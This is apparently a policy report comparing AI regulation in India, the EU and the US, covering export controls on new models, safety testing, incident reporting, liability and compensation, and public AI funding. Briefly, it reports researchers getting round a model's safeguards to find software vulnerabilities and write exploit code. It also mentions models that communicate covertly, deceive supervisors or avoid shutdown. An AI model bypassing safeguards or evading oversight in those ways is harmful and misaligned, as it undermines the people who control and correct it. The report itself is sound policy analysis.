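Anthropic, the American company where Amlan Mohanty now works, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

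Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

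The legal basis was export control, which normally restricts the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can also count as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to researchers at Amazon who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested several of its older models and some competitors' models and found they could do the same.

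Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also rejects more harmless requests. CAISI tested the safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the government's notice that "a license is no longer required" for the two models. Fable returned on 1 July, while Anthropic restored Mythos to a set of American organisations and kept working with the government on wider access.

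This account comes mostly from Anthropic, which lost its product, so it may understate the danger. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but complained that the June order did not follow such a process.

OpenAI faced a milder restriction. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and began a preview on 26 June. In its statement, reproduced in MLex's *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, not that the government had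 approved them.

By 8 July those limits had also ended. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that the government had cleared the model, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

These are probably the American restrictions that S. Krishnan, India's IT secretary, mentioned in July, though he did not name any models in the remarks that Prokerala published on 19 July. Although the US government had lifted both restrictions by then, it had intervened twice in two weeks.

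### The unpublished federal framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In late September, the White House announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies. The vice president presented both as evidence that the administration preferred working with companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

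Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The left-leaning think tank has a good point, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its newest model overnight will find it hard to refuse a request for early access. But the federal framework lacks the protections of a licensing system, which would let a company apply, learn the criteria and appeal against a refusal.

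The secrecy also affects other countries. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, India's testers could be denied access even when a developer wants to cooperate.

There are also doubts about the testers' independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report informally to one of its own offices.

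### India's advice on loss of control

India has no separate rules for powerful models. The closest is a short passage in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* on loss of control, one of the committee's six risk categories. The committee worried that advanced systems could communicate through covert protocols or cooperate in ways that spread disinformation and weaken security.

It recommended human review at critical decision points, so that a person can override an AI system before it causes harm. Where people are too slow to step in, it suggested circuit breakers, automated checks or built-in limits. Critical sectors should also monitor and test their systems regularly, keep audit trails and have procedures for reporting problems.

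Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to balance its grid. Under this advice, an engineer would have to approve any decision to cut off a district. An automatic limit would stop the agent from disconnecting more than a set amount of power within a few seconds, too fast for an engineer to react. Logs would later show what the agent did and what triggered the limit.

These are sensible precautions, but they fall mainly on the electricity company. The committee did not ask the model's developer to check, before release, whether the model deceives its supervisors or tries to avoid being switched off. The electricity company would struggle to find out, since it probably rents the model from abroad and sees only its output.

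### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

The IndiaAI Safety Institute would be expected to examine such models. The committee wanted it to test AI systems, research risks, draft standards, train officials and advise ministries. It also wanted the Institute to issue guidance on how existing laws apply to AI and to represent India in the international network of safety institutes. The Institute would have a hub-and-spoke structure, with a central secretariat for research and drafting.

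None of these functions lets the Institute demand access to a model. If a foreign developer refuses to cooperate, the Institute can test only what any customer can use. Such tests can still be valuable, for example to check whether safeguards that work in English fail in Tamil or Bengali, which developers abroad may not have tested well. But the Institute could not examine a model before release, try a version without safeguards or see the developer's own test results.

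The government's recent work has focused on tools rather than inspections. IAPP reports that by late July 2026 the wider programme for safe and trusted AI was supporting 13 research projects on subjects such as bias, privacy and deepfake detection. In April the government also set up a high-level group of ministries to coordinate AI policy, but this does not give the Institute legal powers.

Few safety institutes can require developers to let them test models, though the EU's AI Office is an exception. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute both depend on agreements with developers, yet Anthropic let the US government and the British institute test Fable's safeguards before launch. India could seek similar agreements without passing a law, but it would have to offer something in return, such as skilled testers or expertise in Indian languages.

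### One model released in all three places

Suppose a company in Toronto plans to release a new chatbot in March 2027. The model has a trillion parameters and was trained on 40 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above both the European and the Californian thresholds. The company has annual revenue of $2 billion and has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

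| Place | What it must file or publish by release | Tests | Incident reports after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notice to the Commission, training data summary, safety framework and model report | Evaluation for systemic risks, usually with outside evaluators | Two to 15 days |
| California | Public safety framework and transparency report | Its own choice, as its framework describes | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
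| New York | Similar public documents, and a filing with the new office | Its own choice, as its framework describes | 72 hours |
| US, federal | Nothing compulsory | Early access for the government, if the company agrees | None specific to AI models |
| India | Nothing specific to powerful models | None | Six hours for cybersecurity incidents |

The company's EU obligations start long before March. It has to notify the Commission once it knows training will cross the threshold, and name a representative in the EU before release. It does not have to wait for approval, but the AI Office can later ask for its evidence and test the model. A serious violation could cost the company up to $60 million, or 3% of its revenue.

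In the US, the company could publish much the same documents in California and New York. The federal government would probably ask for early access if it considered the model a possible cyber threat. Refusing would be less risky for the company than for Anthropic, because US export controls mainly cover technology that is in the United States or comes from there. The company would lose some of that protection if it ran the model in American data centres.

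In India, the company can release the model without telling anyone. It still has to follow general laws, and the labelling rules for synthetic images, audio and video might apply, depending partly on whether the chatbot counts as an intermediary. The junior minister Jitin Prasada did not settle this question when asked in Parliament in July, replying that it depends on the service and on what the AI system does, according to IAPP.

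Now suppose thieves copy the model in April, but nobody is hurt. Under the Code of Practice, the company has to tell the AI Office within five days. California does not require a report, because SB 53 covers stolen models only if the theft leads to death or injury. New York would require one within 72 hours if the theft met its definition of a safety incident. India could have the shortest deadline, because CERT-In requires attacks on AI systems to be reported within six hours, but it is unclear whether the rule applies to a theft from servers in Toronto.

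The result would be different if the company discovered that its model could help novices make a dangerous virus. That is not a cybersecurity incident, so the company would have no clear duty to tell anyone in India. The Indian government can block websites and apps on grounds such as national security, as it did with TikTok in 2020. It could block the chatbot too, but only if it found out about the danger. It has no power to make the company explain what it knows.

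### Whether India can rely on other governments' checks

India has a good case for regulating only applications. Foreign companies make most of the leading models, and Indian regulators have little influence over training decisions made in San Francisco. They have more influence over a bank that uses such a model, because the bank has an office in Mumbai, a licence it could lose and a regulator that already inspects it. India would also benefit from foreign rules without having to enforce them. The safety frameworks that California requires are public, and a developer that fixes a flaw for the EU's AI Office will usually fix it for Indian users too.

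This approach does not work well for misuse by individuals. If a criminal in India uses a chatbot to attack a hospital's computers, a sector regulator has no intermediary, such as a bank or employer, to supervise. The police can prosecute the criminal afterwards, but the safeguards that might have prevented the attack are in the model. India depends entirely on the developer and on foreign governments, which may not test for the languages or the kinds of fraud that matter most in India. Much of what they learn is also confidential. Incident reports go to Brussels or Sacramento, and the American benchmark is classified.

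The June directive also exposed India's dependence on foreign supply. An American letter cut off users in India for nearly three weeks, and the Indian government had no part in the decision. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the episode as part of a shift in which access to frontier models becomes a national security decision instead of a matter for open politics. Indian companies have a lot at stake. Anthropic has announced, for example, that the Indian IT company Tata Consultancy Services will provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees.

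An Indian law could require the Toronto company to share its test results, but it would not solve the supply problem, because Washington could still restrict an American model. To guard against that, Indian companies need several suppliers or models of their own. By late July, the government had identified 20 proposals for Indian models, eight of them for small ones.

India could more easily reduce its dependence on foreign checks. It could require developers above a computing threshold to send the Safety Institute the reports they already prepare for the EU and California, and to notify it of serious incidents. This would cost those companies little and would not affect start-ups that build on their models. The requirement would be compatible with a light-touch policy because it would not amount to a licence, but it would mean regulating the underlying technology, which the committee advised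 against in 2025. By July 2026, Indian policymakers were working on a framework for the risks of frontier models, according to Prokerala.

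## Enforcing the rules and compensating people who are harmed

A duty to test a model or report an incident has little effect unless an authority can punish companies that ignore it, and punishing a company does not compensate the people it harmed. India's committee left enforcement and compensation mostly to existing ministries, regulators and courts. A welfare system in the southern state of Telangana had already shown how hard it can be to get redress from these bodies, especially when a government is at fault.

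### The Samagra Vedika case

Samagra Vedika is software that links records on Telangana's residents from many government databases. It uses entity resolution, which determines whether records with similar names and addresses belong to the same person. The state used it to find people who claimed subsidised food but seemed too well off to qualify.

In 2021 the software confused Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller in Hyderabad, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. As a result, his family could not get the cheap grain that India's food security law guarantees to the poor. Ali had cancer, and his wife, Bismillah Bee, went from office to office during the pandemic trying to prove that they had no car, but officials believed the software. Al Jazeera and The Reporters' Collective, an Indian group of investigative journalists, reported the case in January 2024. They also found that Telangana had cancelled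 more than 1.8 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019, although it is unclear how many the software had flagged.

In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancelled cards again, this time through field visits. By July officials had processed about 206,000 applications and found 15,471 of the households (7.5%) eligible after all. That percentage is only a rough guide to the error rate, because it leaves out families who never applied for a new check.

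### India's coordinating bodies

The committee's main institutional proposal was an AI Governance Group, which MeitY created on 13 April 2026 as the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). IAPP described it as India's first formal, top-level body for coordinating AI policy across ministries.

MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), the order that set up the group, lists ten members. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, is the chair, and his junior minister, Jitin Prasada, is vice-chair. The other members are the Principal Scientific Adviser, the Chief Economic Adviser, the head of NITI Aayog, a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat, and the top civil servants for IT, telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology.

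The committee had wanted the Principal Scientific Adviser to chair the group, and had suggested seats for the RBI, the securities regulator, the competition commission and the Data Protection Board. A minister chairs it instead, which gives it more political weight, but those four bodies, which can fine companies, are not members. IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* stresses that regulators keep their own roles, and nothing in the order lets the group overrule them.

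The AIGEG's job is to coordinate policy, study gaps in the law and issue guidelines on holding companies to account. It cannot fine anyone, demand documents or hear complaints. MeitY also gave it tasks that the committee had not proposed, including assessing the effects of AI on jobs, though the labour ministry has no seat in the group. The group is supposed to sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", based on data, skills, legal frameworks and the capacity to help workers adjust. Danger to the people affected is not a separate criterion, so a system like Samagra Vedika, which had plenty of data, might well have counted as ready to deploy.

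The order sets no schedule of meetings, and it is unclear whether the group has met. Two weeks after the group was created, Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that it was set to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies, including chatbot developers. The Guidelines, which led to the group's creation, had concluded that India needed no separate law, so the group was already moving away from them.

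An expert committee advises the group. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) gives three of the committee's six seats to industry associations: NASSCOM, which represents software companies; the Data Security Council of India, which NASSCOM founded; and MAIT, which represents hardware makers. Two seats go to professors, one of them Ravindran. The MeitY secretary chairs the committee and also sits on the group it advises. The Guidelines had also called for experts in law and national security, but the order reserves no seats for them, or for consumers or welfare recipients.

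### Progress on the action plan

Setting up these two bodies was the first of eleven short-term tasks in the action plan of the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. The committee did not define "short-term", so MeitY has no fixed deadline, but a year is long enough to compare the plan with the results.

| Short-term task | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Governance Group | Created in April 2026, with a different membership |
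| Expert committee | Created in April 2026 |
| Risk assessment and classification framework | Unclear |
| Review of legal gaps, with proposed amendments | Partly done: deepfake rules in force, and MeitY announced work on an AI law in July |
| Voluntary frameworks | Some joint commitments by developers at the February summit |
| Master circular listing the laws that apply to AI | Unclear |
| Groundwork for an incident database and complaints channels | A draft telecom standard for incident records predates the plan; the rest is unclear |
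| Clear liability rules for developers, deployers and users | Not settled |
| Wider access to computing power, data and models | Continuing |
| Public awareness and training | Under way, including a free national course since November 2025 |
| Tools to reduce bias, protect privacy and detect deepfakes | Thirteen research projects by late July; two detection tools |

Ministries may have done unannounced work on the tasks whose status is "unclear". Still, the most visible progress is on tasks that needed only an official order or public money. The complaints channel and the liability rules would have been more useful to Bismillah Bee than these.

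The committee also wrote that MeitY "may publish a schedule" to ensure compliance with its voluntary accountability measures "in the next 9-12 months". This period could apply to publishing the schedule or to companies' compliance. Counting from the launch, it ended in early November 2026. The wording did not require MeitY to publish a schedule, and it is unclear whether it did.

By then the ministry was preparing a stronger step, the consultation paper on AI that Vaishnaw had promised on 8 October. But on 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper was late. Companies therefore still do not know which of the voluntary measures will become compulsory.

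### Sector regulators

Until Parliament passes a law, enforcement depends mainly on regulators that already have legal powers, and the RBI is probably the strongest. Its FREE-AI committee, which wrote the original seven sutras, also made 26 recommendations in August 2025. The committee recommended that every bank using AI have a policy that its board approves and reviews each year, covering outside suppliers as well as the bank's own models. It also recommended that banks report AI failures, including biased or unexplained decisions, through a tiered system.

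The committee had good reason to start with such basic measures. In an RBI survey of 612 banks and other financial firms, about a fifth were using or developing AI, and fewer than one in five of those kept audit logs. Without a log, neither the RBI nor the customer can work out why a model rejected a loan.

The recommendations are not binding until the RBI writes them into its directions to banks. Even then, customers may get no compensation. The RBI's free ombudsman scheme can order a bank to pay it, but excludes complaints about a bank's commercial judgement, a category that probably includes most refusals to lend.

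The securities regulator has a clearer rule. Since February 2025 it has held brokers and other firms it supervises solely responsible for the output of the AI tools they use, even if they bought the tools from a supplier. An investor who loses money because of a faulty tool does not have to work out whether the broker or the supplier made the mistake. The rule covers only one industry, but it is a year older than the deepfake labelling requirement that Pattanaik counts as India's first binding AI-specific regulation.

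Telecommunications is at an earlier stage. TRAI, the telecom regulator, published draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in networks and services on 30 October 2026. They were still open for comment in early December, after an extension. TRAI had been more ambitious in 2023, when it recommended a new statutory authority for AI and data. It also proposed self-regulation for low-risk uses and stricter duties for high-risk ones, according to *Trusted Connections*, Digital Watch's summary of a conference session.

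According to the same summary, operators use AI to block about 400 million spam calls a day. If only one blocked call in a thousand were genuine, 400,000 genuine calls a day would fail to get through, perhaps including a hospital calling a patient. Most of the callers would never know why, so TRAI would not learn of the problem from complaints alone, but it would if operators had to measure and report wrongly blocked calls.

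MeitY can itself put pressure on companies by arguing that a platform has lost its safe harbour. In mid-2026 it sent WhatsApp notices about a new username feature, which it feared would help fraudsters impersonate people. IAPP reports that this raised the question of whether the government was using safe harbour to approve products before launch. If so, India has a form of prior approval without published criteria or a right of appeal.

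### Graded liability

Regulators mostly punish companies or change their behaviour, while compensation depends on liability, or who must pay for the harm. India's committee favoured graded liability, which would depend on each party's function, the risk of harm and the care taken, as set out in the committee's accountability sutra.

Suppose a private hospital in Lucknow uses a model to sort chest X-rays by urgency. The supplier warns that the model sometimes misses a collapsed lung, so a doctor should look at every scan within an hour. The hospital drops this check to save staff time, and a patient whose scan the model marked as routine dies. Under graded liability, the hospital would bear most of the responsibility. If the supplier had hidden the weakness, the supplier would bear most of it.

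The principle does not make clear who should pay when both the hospital and the supplier were careful. The committee accepted that AI systems may cause harm "despite reasonable precautions", but did not resolve this question. If responsibility depends on care, the patient's family bears the loss in such cases.

The committee also noted the FREE-AI committee's call for a "tolerant" attitude to first-time or one-off errors. Tolerance is sensible for penalties, because firms that expect a fine for every mistake will hide their mistakes, but it is a poor reason to deny compensation. A customer may lose her home because of a bank's first error, and the bank's good record does not help her. The committee emphasised that the rule of law is paramount, but it did not separate leniency towards the company from payment to the victim, which a future law could easily do.

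For now, graded liability is a recommendation. An Indian court would apply ordinary negligence law or, if the patient had paid for treatment, the Consumer Protection Act. That act allows claims for defective products and services but generally does not cover free services, which excludes many chatbot users and most welfare recipients.

### Whether chatbots are intermediaries

Liability for what a chatbot writes depends partly on the chatbot's legal category. An intermediary has immunity, known as safe harbour, only if it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the content. A chatbot composes its own answers, so the committee thought safe harbour would not apply to many systems that generate or modify content, and it recommended amending the act to make this clear.

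Prasada did not settle the question in his answer to Parliament in July. He added that the act is technology-neutral, which is a fair description, but a company can't tell from it which rules to follow.

If a chatbot wrongly tells users that a shopkeeper in Nagpur has a conviction for fraud, his legal options depend on whether the chatbot counts as an intermediary. If it does, he can complain under the IT Rules and may get the claim removed, but the company is immune from damages as long as it meets the conditions. If it does not, he can sue the company for defamation at once, but he cannot rely on the complaint deadlines. Companies therefore have a reason to claim intermediary status when someone sues them and to deny it when MeitY asks about their duties.

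### The data protection act

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has more definite penalties. A company that fails to take reasonable security measures can be fined up to ₹2.5 billion (about €20 million to €25 million). The maximum is ₹2 billion for failing to report a data breach or breaking the rules on children's data, and ₹500 million for most other violations.

The government issued the final rules in mid-November 2025, about a week after the Guidelines. The provisions on the Data Protection Board, which will decide on fines, took effect immediately. Those on consent managers, which are services that let people manage their permissions, followed a year later. Most of the duties on companies, and the fines for breaching them, start in May 2027. Until then, a lender that trains a model on inaccurate customer data does not face these fines.

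From May 2027, India's data regulator will have stronger powers, but people harmed by a data breach will have a weaker legal claim of their own. Fines go to the government, and the new act gives victims no right to compensation. When its main duties start that month, it will also repeal section 43A of the Information Technology Act, which lets people claim compensation if a company's negligence with sensitive data causes them a loss. The new act allows fines of up to ₹10,000 for people who make false or frivolous complaints.

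### Fines and compensation in the EU

The AI Act caps fines at a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the lower figure applies. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the share of turnover is the higher figure, so it sets the maximum fine.

| Violation | Maximum fine | Maximum for a company with €2 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €140 million |
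| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | €60 million |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million |

These are maximum fines, and authorities must consider how serious the violation was and whether the company cooperated. India's data protection fines are instead capped at a fixed amount, which is a little over 1% of this company's turnover but would be trivial for a technology company a hundred times larger.

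Like India's data protection act, the AI Act gives victims no right to damages. People can complain to the national authority, and consumer organisations can bring collective actions, but individuals who want compensation have to use another law. The EU has just strengthened one such law, the Product Liability Directive. The revised directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. Member states have to put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date.

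Under product liability, the victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the Lucknow patient had lived in Lyon, the family would have had a claim against the supplier of a defective model even if the supplier had taken every precaution. The court could have ordered the supplier to disclose evidence. If the case was too technically complex for the family to prove the defect or its effect, but they showed that what they couldn't prove was likely, the court would have presumed it unless the supplier proved otherwise.

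The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so people cannot claim compensation under it when a biased model rejects their application for a job or loan.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help in some of these cases. Victims would still have had to prove that a company was at fault, but courts could have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output and ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement. A woman rejected by a biased hiring model therefore has to rely on national law, EU equality law and the General Data Protection Regulation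 (GDPR), which allows claims for both financial loss and distress when someone misuses personal data.

### Enforcement and lawsuits in the United States

No American agency enforces a general AI law, so enforcement comes from several sources. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whether or not they involve software. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly marked customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance, but the customers received no money. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it much harder for the agency to win refunds.

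State attorneys general enforce state consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws, as well as many of the new AI laws. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million after the Massachusetts attorney general alleged that its lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The attorney general did not need an AI statute to bring these claims. Texas has an AI statute, but it gives companies 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue, and individuals cannot sue under it.

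The US differs most from India in its use of private lawsuits. Tenants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, whose software scored rental applicants, alleging that the scores discriminated against Black and Hispanic people who paid with housing vouchers. In 2024 SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years.

US courts are also deciding whether older law applies to chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge let the mother of a teenager who had died by suicide pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court has ruled on the question. Also in May 2025, a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI. Its chatbot had falsely linked him to embezzlement, but the only person who saw the answer had not believed it.

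American victims can sue on this scale because many can join a single case and lawyers often work for a share of the winnings. India's professional rules forbid lawyers from taking a share, and its courts have more than 50 million pending cases, so they can take years to apply the existing laws that India's committee relies on. In August 2026, just after ordering platforms to remove deepfakes of a government minister, the Bombay High Court asked why victims of clearly abusive content had to go to court at all.

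### What a wrongly excluded family could obtain

A family in Bismillah Bee's position would get very little from India's AI policy today. The Guidelines are meant for anyone who develops or deploys AI, which can include a state government, but they are not binding on companies or the state. The AIGEG cannot hear the family's complaint. Its members all work for the central government, while Telangana runs its own ration system. No sector regulator supervises welfare software the way the RBI supervises banks.

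Older laws are more useful. Under the National Food Security Act of 2013, the family can complain to a district officer and appeal to a state food commission. The act also promises a cash allowance to entitled people who do not receive their grain, but a family that the software has removed from the list must first prove it is entitled. An official who ignores the district officer's decision without good reason faces a fine of at most ₹5,000. The family can also ask the High Court to restore its ration card. Courts can award compensation when the state violates fundamental rights, but they have done so mostly in cases such as deaths in custody.

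The data protection act will add limited protection in May 2027. A state may use people's data without their consent to provide benefits, but it must make reasonable efforts to keep the data accurate. The Data Protection Board could therefore fine Telangana for confusing two men with similar names, although the family would get none of the money. The right to correct data is less certain to help, because it mostly covers data that people gave voluntarily or with their consent, and the car registration that caused the problem belonged to someone else.

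In the EU, the AI Act binds public authorities, and its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets welfare benefits. Software that only follows fixed rules might not meet the Act's definition of AI, but a system that infers matches from data probably would. Once in force, the high-risk rules would require a fundamental-rights assessment and let the family demand an explanation, but a system already in use has until August 2030 to comply. Each member state decides to what extent its own authorities can be fined.

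European families have a better chance of compensation under the GDPR, which also covers governments. It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, and in 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to officials who trust a database more than the person whose case they are deciding.

Even so, victims may depend on politics more than on the courts. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring model. The data protection regulator fined the authority twice, a total of about €6.5 million. The parents' main compensation, at least €30,000 each, came from a special scheme that the government set up after a public scandal, which also led the government to resign in January 2021.

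An American family would have the strongest protection before its benefits were cut. The Supreme Court ruled in 1970 that a state must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare benefits. For food assistance, the state normally has to send notice at least ten days before a cut, and a family that asks for a hearing in time usually keeps its benefits until the decision. These rules apply whether a clerk or a computer made the mistake. Under the same rules, the family in Telangana would have kept its food benefits while officials checked who owned the car. A state that wrongly cuts benefits must restore what the family lost, but usually no more than twelve months' worth.

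None of this comes from AI law. The FTC has little authority over a state acting as a government, and a state's attorney general would normally defend the welfare agency rather than sue it. Since April 2025, federal policy has required federal agencies to test high-impact AI and offer people a way to appeal, but it does not bind states or give anyone a right to sue.

It is also hard to win damages from an American state, because states have legal immunity. In Michigan, an automated system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015, and the state seized wages and tax refunds from many of them. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that victims could sue for damages. Michigan settled for $20 million, and a judge approved the payments in 2024, more than ten years after the state switched the system on.

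## Promoting innovation and measuring the cost of rules

Weak remedies are one drawback India accepts by regulating AI lightly. Supporters expect companies that spend less on lawyers and audits to build more AI, and banks, hospitals and farmers to start using it sooner. This is hard to test in India because the government also funds AI. If a start-up in Chennai succeeds, cheap computing power may have helped it more than the absence of an AI law.

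### The IndiaAI Mission

In March 2024 the Cabinet approved ₹103.7 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, then about $1.25 billion. The largest share pays for computing. Developers train models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Few Indian start-ups can afford to buy them, so data-centre companies bid to supply them and the government pays part of the hourly price for approved users. By February 2026 the Mission had more than 38,000 GPUs and a target of 100,000, according to the government's note on the *India AI Governance Guidelines*.

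The average winning price after three rounds of bidding was nearly ₹115 per GPU-hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Users pay a subsidised price of about ₹65, according to Sahdev's *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026).

The supply of GPUs has exceeded demand. In October a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". By August the government had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,000 GPUs running day and night would supply that in about ten days. The total probably excludes the larger grants to companies that train their own models, because in 2025 the government promised the start-up Sarvam 4,096 GPUs for six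 months, or almost 18 million GPU-hours.

The government is now likely to encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates. For the next 10,000 GPUs, it plans to buy five years of computing time and allocate it as applications come in. The official gave example prices of ₹168 an hour for an AMD chip and ₹57 for an older Intel one. At those prices, the purchase would cost about ₹74 billion or ₹25 billion, compared with ₹103.7 billion for the whole Mission. If demand stays low, taxpayers will bear the loss instead of the suppliers.

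Sahdev objects to the Mission's spending on computing, which takes more than 40% of its funds. He argues that computing gets cheaper every year without public help, while nobody but the government will collect good data in India's many languages. The low uptake supports his argument. But a start-up that needs GPUs this year cannot wait for prices to fall, so the case for shifting money to data is stronger than the case for ending the subsidy.

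The Mission does fund some data through its AIKosh platform, which offered more than 9,500 datasets and 273 models in February. It also supports Indian models, and by August its work on applications had produced 62 prototypes and 20 solutions in use. To build skills, the government had awarded 686 fellowships at 178 institutions and opened 27 data and AI labs by late July, with another 188 on the way, according to IAPP.

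In some cases the government wants a share of the company in return for subsidies. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* links a planned stake of 1% to 2% to the subsidised computing time Sarvam received. The stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million at the $1.5 billion valuation in Sarvam's latest funding round. Even a stake this small would give the government a financial interest in a company that its future AI law would regulate.

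### Sandboxes and support for small firms

India's committee also recommended regulatory sandboxes for supervised testing, and its action plan schedules pilots in high-risk fields for the medium term. The Reserve Bank of India has run a sandbox for financial products since 2019, so the country has some experience with them.

The AI Act originally gave every EU member state until August 2026 to set up at least one AI sandbox. A company in a sandbox agrees a test plan with the authority running it, which advises the company on how to meet the Act's requirements. If the company follows the plan in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaching the Act during the test, but people it harms can still claim compensation. At the end, the company gets a report it can use as evidence of compliance. Small firms get priority and normally pay nothing.

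A sandbox is more valuable where the rules outside it are strict. The hiring-software company in Pune would gain a lot from a year of free advice on the EU's high-risk duties. In India, it has no binding AI duties for a sandbox to waive, so it would gain mainly a certificate and some contact with officials.

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements studied the sandbox that Britain's financial regulator opened in 2016. Firms entered in groups at different times, so the economists could compare firms in the sandbox with similar firms that entered later. Entry raised the capital a firm obtained by about 15%. However, the regulator had selected these firms, and investors may have valued that selection more than the test.

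The EU also gives small firms free or cheap time on its public supercomputers. The US government relies more on private money and tries to remove obstacles to building data centres. Trump's July 2025 order on data-centre permits covers AI sites that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and opens federal land to them. A smaller public programme, the National AI Research Resource pilot, has provided computing time to researchers since 2024. Texas's AI law includes a sandbox that allows tests of up to three years.

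### The Indian committee's copyright proposal

On most of the tasks compared so far, the EU has the strictest rules and India some of the lightest, but copyright may be an exception. In December 2025, a committee of the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which oversees copyright, proposed that AI companies pay for almost all the copyrighted work they use in training. Ikigai Law's *Exploring The DPIIT's Working Paper On Generative AI And Copyright* (2025) describes the plan in detail.

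The government would give all developers a blanket licence to train on any work they can lawfully access. Copyright holders could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a fixed percentage of an AI system's global gross revenue once they sell it commercially. A government-appointed committee would set the rate and review it every three years. Developers would also have to pay for systems they have already trained.

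A new non-profit body would collect the money. Developers would tell it roughly what data they had used. It would divide the royalties among music, books, films and other classes of work, and each field's copyright society would pass them on. Only authors who register their works would get paid. A developer that denied using other people's work would have to prove it.

The committee did not propose a rate. If it were 2% of worldwide revenue, an American company that earned $10 billion from its chatbot, including $200 million in India, would owe $200 million, all of its Indian revenue. It would probably fight the rule in court or withdraw from India. A start-up in Chennai with revenue of ₹100 million would owe ₹2 million and would not have to negotiate with publishers.

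The committee considered and rejected the main alternatives:

- An exception for text and data mining (copying works so that software can analyse them) would pay creators nothing.
- A right to opt out would put the work on creators, who could not tell whether developers had respected it.
- Individual licences would be impossible to negotiate on this scale, and start-ups would suffer most.
- Voluntary collective licences would let copyright societies hold out for high prices.

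Nasscom, which had a seat on the committee, dissented because it wanted an exception for text and data mining with an opt-out. MeitY supported the licence, according to Storyboard18, although the Guidelines it had released a month earlier favoured allowing text and data mining.

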